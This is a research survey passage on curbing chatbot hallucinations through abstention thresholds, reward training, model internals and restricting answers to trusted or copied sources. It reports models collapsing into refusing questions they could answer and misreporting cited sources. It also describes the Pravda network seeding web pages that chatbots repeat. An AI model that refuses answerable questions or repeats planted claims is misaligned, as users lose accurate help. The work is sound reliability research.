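With 500 graded questions and α = 5%, the threshold must be set so that the system gives at most 24 wrong answers to those questions. The chance that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of graded questions. This bound holds even if the signal is poor, but the system then abstains more. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used agreement among responses as the signal and report that errors stayed within the bound on several sets of questions answered from memory.

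The guarantee is weak because it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. If the system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong, it stays within the limit, but a quarter of the answers citizens receive are wrong. The method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims instead for a guarantee about the answers given.

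A strict limit of that kind requires a model to abstain on a minimum share of questions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte on methods that make no assumption about how the data are distributed. If a model would get a share μ of questions wrong, and at most a share α of its answers may be wrong, any such method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For example, a model that would get 40% of questions wrong must abstain on at least 37% of all questions to keep errors to 5% of its answers. Abstaining on 37% is enough only if the model would have got all of those questions wrong.

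Conformal guarantees also assume exchangeability, meaning that new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones. This assumption fails for a public service when the law changes or a new group of people starts using the service. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tuned thresholds on separate graded questions but claimed no conformal guarantee, citing such shifts as an example of what could invalidate one. The guarantee also depends on the grading. If graders accept outdated deadlines as correct, the guarantee does not limit how often the system gives them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* makes a similar point about systems that turn questions into database queries, where the choice of correctness labels determines the reported risk.

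### How a reward teaches abstention

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. The model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule with L = 1.

Their training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times, then subtracts the group's average points from each attempt's points to get its advantage. A positive advantage makes that kind of reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, three are abstentions and three are wrong, the average is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125.

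| Attempt | Points, right answers only | Advantage | Points, three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.125 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.875 |

When only right answers earn points, training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. The three-way reward mildly encourages abstentions and strongly discourages wrong answers. GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's points, here 0.78. This keeps their signs and gives +1.44 for right answers, +0.16 for abstentions and −1.12 for wrong answers.

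Training encourages the model to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, meaning that fewer than half of its answers are right. With r right and w wrong answers among G attempts, the average reward is (r − w)/G, so an abstention has an advantage of (w − r)/G. If the model gave five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage would be −0.375, and training would discourage it.

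*TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold and proposes an abstention reward that varies with difficulty. Abstaining would earn +1 on a question the model always gets wrong, 0 on one it gets right half the time, and −1 on one it always gets right.

### Results of reward training

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024, and tested them on four sets of factual questions: CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require facts from several documents. The models answered from memory in one condition and with retrieved documents in the other, and a judge model graded the answers.

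The comparisons included prompting without training, and fine-tuning, in which the model practises writing the correct answers. In R-Tuning, the experimenters had the model practise "I don't know" on questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts. RLKF is an earlier reward method for teaching models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Another version used GRPO but gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers. With retrieved documents, Llama's averages over the four sets were:

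| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 59% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 55% |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, abstentions treated as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

TruthRL gave fewer right answers than the GRPO version that treated abstentions as wrong, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.27. It gave more right answers than the untrained model, but when answering from memory it gave slightly fewer, and 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. In one condition, Qwen answering from memory, R-Tuning gave fewer wrong answers than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones. A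 threshold of 50% is far too low for some services. At the student-finance chatbot's penalty of 9, the TruthRL version of Llama in the table would lose about 1.25 points per question.

The grader was as important as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with an exact-match program, it marked many right answers as wrong. The model trained with this grader answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions incorrectly and essentially none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The benefit was also smaller for larger models. With retrieved documents, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 45% to 16% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27% to 18% for one with 32 billion.

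Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a, then abstaining pays when a > 2p − 1, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" to the four options. The last two columns give the percentages right, wrong and abstained:

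| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. At a reward of 0, Granite answered few questions and got about 71% of those right. That accuracy would also have justified answering them at a reward of 0.3, where the threshold is 65%, but at that reward Granite stopped answering altogether. Qwen kept answering, but it gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right ones per 100 questions than the untrained Qwen given the same five options. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

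On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reward training, this version got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. A version trained without this fine-tuning, and with a somewhat higher abstention reward, got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. When the model that had learned to abstain did answer, it was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the other version.

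Long answers need a different reward, because one reply can contain both true and false claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on short and long answers together. A short answer earned 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, and an abstention earned 0.1, so abstaining had a higher expected score only when the chance of being right was below 10%. For a long answer, a judge model split the text into claims and gave a point only if it could verify all of them. It deducted a little for garbled text and for saying too little.

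In the version that Wang and colleagues used in their later tests, Qwen's wrong answers on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 66% to 29%, and its right answers rose from 34% to 45%. On questions about a supplied document, the share of answers with no false claims rose from 47% to 79%. But readers would also learn less from these answers, which shrank from an average of 8.5 claims to 4.2. Multiplying these averages by the share of correct claims gives about 7.1 true claims per answer before training and 3.9 afterwards.

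On FActScore, a test that Qwen answered from memory, the number of true claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. The share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, partly because the trained model declined about 30% of the questions and Wang and colleagues counted a reply without claims as correct. When they rewarded the models for making more claims, the answers became longer and less accurate.

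Terven and colleagues compared reward training with their selector. They trained four versions of Qwen3-14B, three times each, with a confidence threshold stated in the question. Three of the versions earned points that matched the stated threshold, and the fourth used a fixed penalty. Tested at 65% and 85%, which training had not used, the results on trivia questions were:

| System | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
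|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated | 79% | 43% |
| Four reward-trained versions | 28% to 46% | 22% to 31% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 14.5% |

The selector's three training runs took under two hours in total, while the twelve runs of reward training took almost 24 hours. The rewards made the model more cautious but hardly taught it to follow the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% halved the selector's coverage, but lowered coverage by about two percentage points in the reward-trained version that had practised each question at several thresholds. One likely reason is that when every attempt in a group is an answer, a stricter threshold lowers all their points equally, and subtracting the group average cancels the change.

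This does not refute TruthRL, because Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions and graded by exact match, a method that ruined TruthRL's own training. A reviewer, with suggestions from ChatGPT, checked 150 of the responses and found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia questions.

### Silence without knowledge

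The main objection to abstention rewards is that models learn to abstain without learning to recognise what they don't know. Abstaining is the easier of the two to learn. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, and right answers rose significantly only later.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a model can get stuck abstaining. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where an abstention always has a positive advantage. Once the model abstains in every attempt at a question, all attempts earn the same points, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

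Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can drift towards declining every question during training, even when the scoring rule favours answering some. This can happen if answering every question would lose points on average and the model decides whether to answer from a limited signal shared across questions. Learning to decline hard questions then makes the model more likely to decline easy ones too.

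Developers usually guard against such drift with an anchor, a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. But both the anchor and the reward have little effect when the model rarely answers. If the model answers with probability P, the effect of each is multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the model appears to be improving. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model eventually started answering again.

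They also found that GRPO can cancel a high penalty. Suppose a group of eight responses has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, which is penalized 9 points. The average score is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the wrong answer's advantage, after dividing by the standard deviation, is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, it is also −2.65. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so a model trained for a 90% confidence threshold could instead learn to answer at 50%.

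Che and colleagues propose leaving the decision to abstain out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence c. Its reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for a right answer. If the true chance of being right is q, the first part is highest on average when c = q, so it favors accurate confidence reports. After training, the operator sets a confidence threshold below which the system abstains, and can change it without retraining.

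The extra reward for being right is necessary because a wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 gets the maximum score for accurately reported confidence. For example, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B abstained on 99% of mathematics problems after training with this confidence score as its reward, compared with 3% before training.

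Abstention may also fail to carry over to new questions. When Terven and colleagues moved from trivia to Natural Questions without adjusting anything, the share of the selector's answers that were wrong rose from 14.5% to 43%. Every system they tested scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better. Correcting some grading errors brought the selector's score close to zero but did not show that the selector was worth using.

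Changing the instructions alone can undo the training. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system message. The model had learned to abstain when instructed to, so an operator who rewrites the system message should test the system again.

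Training models to reason creates the opposite problem by making them abstain less. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers had trained the models. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

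The worked example suggests why. Reasoning training usually rewards only right answers, so it discourages abstentions as much as errors. If that is the cause, a better reward should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. Wang and colleagues started with MiMo-7B, which had already been through reasoning training. After training with their rewards, it declined 84% of unanswerable mathematics problems, up from 41%. But this test contained only unanswerable problems, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

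TruthRL addresses the objection better because its results include questions that other methods could answer. On CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%, whereas some of the other methods were wrong on nearly all. During training, abstentions became rarer in groups of attempts where at least one was right. Its abstentions therefore depended on what the model could answer, but it probably also withheld some right answers, since the version that never abstained gave more right answers.

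### Inside the model

Some evidence suggests that models already have the information they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but their answers often don't reflect this. Nguyen and colleagues traced how this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One experiment compared two scores just before a model wrote its first word. It subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention from the score of the most likely word to begin an answer. The sign of this margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the scores did reflect the difference, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

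Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable valve to each component of a model to find out which ones produce the margin. They trained the valves to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once under pressure to open every valve and once under pressure to close them all. Components that influenced the decision resisted the pressure. These components, which Nguyen and colleagues call the commit-abstain circuit, made up 2% to 12% of each model.

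The components that favour answering are mostly in earlier layers. Up to about 80% of the way through the model, the margin builds towards an answer even on questions that the model will eventually decline. The components that favour abstaining act mostly after that, and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening them up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. The model became more cautious but no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

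Reading the components separately worked better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on each component's contribution, and it decided correctly whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the models themselves, which suggests that the circuit holds useful information. The circuit-based classifier outperformed HaMI, an existing detector that also reads internal states, by only about two percentage points. Without further training, it also beat the models' own margins on two new sets of questions, by about seven points on average.

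The experiment tested whether a question could be answered, not whether the model's answer would be right. The classifier might flag a question with a false premise but miss a wrong answer about a tax deadline, because someone who knew the rule could answer the question about the deadline.

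## Experiments on restricting the sources of answers

A chatbot that looks up a tax deadline doesn't have to judge how well it remembers the date. Operators can therefore make answers more truthful by controlling what the system looks up. They can do this loosely, by asking the model in its prompt to prefer certain sources, or more strictly, by having the search tool enforce a list of permitted domains, confining the system to a curated corpus, or letting it output only passages copied from documents.

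The system can go wrong in several ways. It may use a bad source, or its search may miss the document that contains the answer. Even with the right document, the model may misread the passage or mix in something it learned in training. Stricter restrictions rule out more of these errors:

| Restriction | What it guarantees | Wrong source | Missed document | Misread passage | Training knowledge mixed in |
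|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | nothing | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Domain list enforced by the search tool | every retrieved page comes from a listed site | only within listed sites | possible | possible | possible |
| Curated corpus, no other access | the operator vetted every retrieved document | if the vetting failed or the document is out of date | possible | possible | possible |
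| Copied passages only | every word of the answer stands in a document | as for the collection it copies from | possible | no rewording, but possibly the wrong passage | ruled out |

### Web search with a request for citations

An operator can add "prefer official sources" to a prompt in a minute, but the model may ignore it. A field comparison in Iceland tested a prompt instruction of this kind with a list of trusted domains. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) told models to support every factual claim with a citation but let them choose the sources, so the results show how well web search and a prompt instruction work when sources are unrestricted.

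Short factual questions no longer test this well. GPT-5 with web search answers 95% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the answers in the test's key are wrong. Fan and colleagues therefore assembled 950 harder opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. They drew the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of which had few citations, and the medical questions from published guidelines. After each of the first two replies, another language model wrote a follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns.

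A judge model then split the replies into claims and looked up the cited sources. It could open full texts, including PDFs, whereas many automatic graders see only search-engine snippets. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For example, one reply cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions and counted whole replies instead of claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 in programming.

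These are the hallucination rates without and with web search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where the answers depended on details in particular documents. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law. The model's rate rose by two points, which is too small to mean much, since the rate on the same questions varied from 25.7% to 33.5% when only reasoning effort changed.

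For research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. With search, Opus's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, while claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the reference errors from the overall rates leaves the claims that cited a real source but misreported it:

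| Share of claims on research questions | Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% → 7.0% | 28.1% → 6.4% |
| Correct reference that does not support the claim | 45.4% → 22.6% | 47.2% → 46.2% |
| Neither fault | 16.0% → 70.4% | 24.7% → 47.4% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the wrong references from both models. It halved the share of claims in which Opus misreported a real source, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still became somewhat more reliable, because search gave it many more correct references to report on. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source did not support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

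Fan and colleagues suggest that references are easier to get right than details because paper titles appear on many web pages, whereas details usually appear only in the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, see little more than its abstract, and make up the rest. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of Claude's advantage, since it may have chosen more sources that it could read. An operator can avoid this problem by storing documents as plain text that the system can open in full.

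Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first replies also reappeared in later ones, because the model processes the whole conversation before each answer. An operator who tests only single questions will miss these repeated errors. In programming, however, hallucinations became rarer in later turns, as the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

The judge was more reliable on references than on content. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten research replies, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 88% of the content decisions. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. Disagreement of that size could not explain Opus's fall from 84% to 30%, but it could affect comparisons between models with similar scores.

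Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, and the newer ones probably hallucinate less. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8%, compared with 64.8% for the earlier GPT-5-thinking. A model that can open PDFs should also misreport fewer papers.

### Limiting search to trusted sites

With an enforced domain list, the search tool drops every page from an unlisted site before the model can see it, however the user words the question.

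One argument for such lists is that people try to manipulate what chatbots find on the open web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten chatbots for false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish propaganda in many languages. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their replies. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web with text to influence AI systems.

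Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, audited four chatbots and found that 5% of the replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argued that deliberate poisoning does little to explain these references. In their view, chatbots cite Pravda pages mainly when reputable outlets have published little on a topic, a gap known as a data void, and a search finds nothing better.

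The two rates differ partly because the audits used different questions. NewsGuard started from false stories that the network had already spread, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a propagandist. Its figure therefore measures how chatbots respond under pressure and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see the claims. Data voids better explain the uneven pattern of citations, but that doesn't rule out intent, because someone who wanted chatbots to cite propaganda would do well to publish it where no other sources competed with it.

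A domain list keeps the planted pages out in either case. If they were crowding out good pages, the good pages rise in the search results. If no good page exists, the system has nothing to cite and must abstain or answer from what it learned in training. A public body can sometimes fill the gap itself. For example, the tax office can publish a page that corrects a false rumour about student taxes and add that page to the index.

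A list of approved sites does not guarantee that every page on them is reliable. An official domain can still show last year's deadline, and the rule that a student needs may be on a university website that nobody thought to list.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise that searches trusted sites before the open web. In this system, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, first answers from memory and rates its confidence in the answer's claims. If the rating is high enough, the system gives that answer without searching. Otherwise it identifies the subject of the question, searches sources chosen for that subject, such as medical or legal databases, and discards irrelevant documents. The model then writes a new answer, and the system checks each claim against the documents. If no useful document remains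 or the answer fails the check, the system searches the open web. If that fails too, it apologises instead of answering.

A second model, Gemma 3 27B, compared these answers with those of Llama alone on questions from five existing tests:

| Test | Questions compared | Tiered system better | Tie | Llama alone better | Claims the documents did not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA (who held a post when) | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 | 13.6% |
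| MMLU Global Facts (statistics) | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 | 33.1% |
| FreshQA (current events, false premises) | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 | 15.5% (34 questions) |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 | 15.1% |
| HaluEval (general questions) | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 21.2% |

TimeQA originally had 150 questions, but 64 produced no result because the search service's quota ran out. The tiered system's advantage was clearest on exact dates and figures, which a small model retains poorly. On general questions, what Llama had memorized was often as good as what the search found.

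The experiment doesn't show that trusted sites were responsible for the gains. Llama alone had no search, so any kind of retrieval might have beaten it. Separating the effect of trusted sites from the effect of retrieval would take a third system that searched the open web from the start. Gemma's preferences also didn't always match accuracy. In about a dozen of the 65 cases that the tiered system lost, it had correctly denied a false premise but at such length that Gemma preferred Llama's plain "no".

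The other losses include errors that a list of trusted sites cannot prevent. In about 14 cases the system accepted a false premise. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, for example, it found reports of his 2022 win and wrongly confirmed a second one. In about nine cases a side topic in a retrieved document distracted it, and in about four it misread a table or list. Haque and colleagues attribute the high rate of unsupported claims on MMLU Global Facts to measurement, because those answers are short and a figure from a different year or in a different unit counts as unsupported. But a figure from the wrong year can misinform users, such as a student who asks for this year's allowance and receives last year's.

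The check on claims can also let unsupported ones through, because it releases any answer whose support score reaches a threshold. Haque and colleagues give 70 as an example threshold.

The system is also less restricted than its name suggests. It skipped retrieval for 20% of the HaluEval questions, and it could always fall back on the open web. To limit it to the listed sources, an operator would have to require retrieval for every question and disable the web fallback, and the system would then apologize more often instead of answering.

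### Confining the system to a curated corpus

A curated corpus restricts sources more tightly than a domain list, because planted pages cannot get in unless someone approves them. However, a model without web access can still draw on what it learned in training.

In an early test of restricted sources, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale (2025) examined commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve material from the publishers' own databases. Some providers had promised citations free of hallucination. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Since publishers vet these databases closely, the errors probably came more from the search and the model than from the sources.

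Those results describe the tools of 2024. HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study and tested newer, general-purpose models on a sample of the full set. With open web search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2's were hallucinations. The two studies' rates can't be compared directly to judge whether accuracy has improved, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, whereas Fan and colleagues counted single claims over three turns and required a citation for each. The newer figures also don't show how the publishers' tools perform today.

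One likely cause of error is a missed document. In the simplest form of RAG, the system searches once, before the model starts to write. That search can fail when the answer depends on several documents that have little in common, as Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of newer designs. The student's question is an example, because the rules on illness and study time may be in one law and the rules on tax benefits in another. A search that matches her question to the first law may miss the second, and the model cannot search again while it writes. Retrieving more passages per search helps only partly, because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input.

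In the newer designs, which Mishra and colleagues call agentic, the model decides when to search and can reword its query after reading the first results. It might find the study-time rule, notice that the rule does not cover tax, and search again. Searching again can recover a missed document, but an error in an early step can also cause errors in later ones. Missing a document matters more in a small corpus, which may contain a rule only once, than on the open web, where another page often repeats it.

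The model may also misreport a document that the search did find. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when given relevant documents. The company Vectara has tracked such errors on a public leaderboard since 2023. Google's FACTS benchmark includes a similar test, in which the model must answer from a document supplied with the question. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on this test, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%.

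The same models scored between 73% and 84% on the part of FACTS that lets them search the web. The two parts use different questions, so the scores don't establish that open search is safer than a supplied document. Still, giving a 2025 model the right document was far from enough to guarantee a grounded answer.

Some of these failures occur because the model draws on knowledge from its training. Fan and colleagues argue that a test of whether a model keeps to a supplied text also measures how well it follows instructions, because the model has to ignore everything else it learned in training. Models are most prone to fill in an answer from that knowledge when the corpus doesn't contain one, and in that case the system should abstain.

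### Answering only in copied passages

An operator can keep a model's training knowledge out of the answer by not letting the model write the answer. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built such a system for the ACL Anthology, a public library of computational linguistics papers. They converted about 114,000 papers to text and divided them into sections of 500 to 5,000 characters. For each query, the system retrieves sections, selects the relevant passages and returns only those passages as the answer.

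The most accurate selector is a small model with 150 million parameters. It reads the query together with a section and labels each piece of text as evidence or not. A simple program then joins passages separated by no more than 20 characters and deletes fragments shorter than 10. Because the model only labels text, it cannot add words of its own. Recski and colleagues also tried large language models as selectors. Those models write out the passages, so an operator would need a program to check that every passage appears in the document.

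Recski and colleagues trained the small model on about 21,000 examples that a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had labelled. To test it, they marked the useful passages themselves in 100 sections, the top five for each of 20 computer-generated queries, and found useful passages in 47 of them. Precision is the share of the words a model selected that the researchers also marked, and recall is the share of the words they marked that the model also selected. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

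| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompted for broader passages | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The paper's title calls this question answering "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that every word comes from a paper. But the best selector still left out more than half of the useful words, and about a third of what it selected was not useful. It was also more cautious than Mistral. It selected nothing in 60 of the 100 sections, although only 53 contained nothing useful, so it missed at least seven sections with useful content. Mistral selected nothing in only 35, so it quoted from at least 18 sections with nothing useful in them.

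The lead over GLM-5 is tentative because it rests on 20 queries. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which passages were useful was difficult and partly subjective, and that they could not properly measure agreement between annotators. They expect the task to be easier in narrower fields. Benefit rules might be one such field, but a test on linguistics papers can't establish how accurate a system would be on them.

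Copying text from sources does not help when the search misses the right document. One test query concerned the conditions under which a method for analysing sentences treats two sequences as equivalent. The query came from a 1991 paper, but all five sections the search returned came from other papers. Recski and colleagues judged two of the sections relevant, so the system could have given accurate quotations on the subject without finding the paper that answered the question.

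The same query shows that copying can make answers hard to read. One of the two sections describes an algorithm in 4,700 characters, of which Recski and colleagues marked only a 92-character sentence about merging "equivalent states". A specialist would understand that sentence, but few others would. In the other section they marked 1,447 of 1,902 characters, so the reader would get most of the original text back. They tested how well models select passages but not how well people understand them, so it is unknown how much copying reduces readability.

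Copying also prevents the system from combining sources. If no document connects the rules on study time with the tax code, the student would receive a paragraph from each and would have to work out for herself whether an extension granted under the study rules preserves her tax benefits. The system also cannot put legal language into plain words or answer in a language that the documents don't use.

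An exact quotation can still mislead. If the selector copies a rule but leaves out the exception in the next sentence, the student may lose her benefits by relying on the answer, even though every word is in the source. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the surrounding paragraph or linking to the passage in the original document. This suits a caseworker who would read the documents anyway. Because she needs every relevant ruling, she might prefer a selector like Mistral, which found 73% of the useful words, even though two-thirds of what it selected was not useful.

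## Tests of whether models abstain when their sources lack the answer

Sooner or later, someone will ask a restricted system a question that its documents don't answer. Suppose the student asks by how many semesters an illness can extend her maximum study time. The right response depends on what the search returns:

| Retrieved documents | Right behaviour |
|---|---|
| The regulation grants up to two extra semesters for illness | Answer "up to two semesters" and cite the regulation |
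| A guidance page explains how to apply after an illness but gives no length | Abstain, and say that the documents don't give the length |
| One page grants two semesters and another grants four, and nothing shows which is in force | Abstain, and point out the contradiction |

If the four-semester page carried a notice that the rule had expired, the contradiction would disappear and the system should answer "two".

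*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two American universities, defines this distinction. Documents are sufficient for a question if they support a plausible and definitive answer, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. By this definition, only the first set in the table is sufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about his train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

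The definition does not require the supported answer to be true. A system can therefore apply it before anyone knows the right answer, but an outdated page can also count as sufficient.

### Failures of retrieval and failures of use

Joren and colleagues used 115 difficult questions to separate errors caused by missing evidence from errors that models made with the evidence in front of them. People judged the documents sufficient for 55% of them. The table gives the percentages right, abstained and wrong:

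| Model | Sufficient documents | Insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 / 5 / 18 | 8 / 73 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

Claude gave 2 wrong answers when the documents were sufficient and 19 when they were not, whereas GPT-4o gave 8 in each case. A better search might therefore have prevented most of Claude's errors, but half of GPT-4o's occurred even though the documents were sufficient. The groups are small, so one question changes a percentage by nearly two points. The models date from 2024 and their scores will go out of date, but operators can still apply the method to any log that keeps the retrieved passages.

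Supplying documents also made the models more likely to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 19% with them, while Claude's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the documents contained the answers to many of the questions. But the right-hand column of the table shows that models also answered when the documents gave them no basis for an answer.

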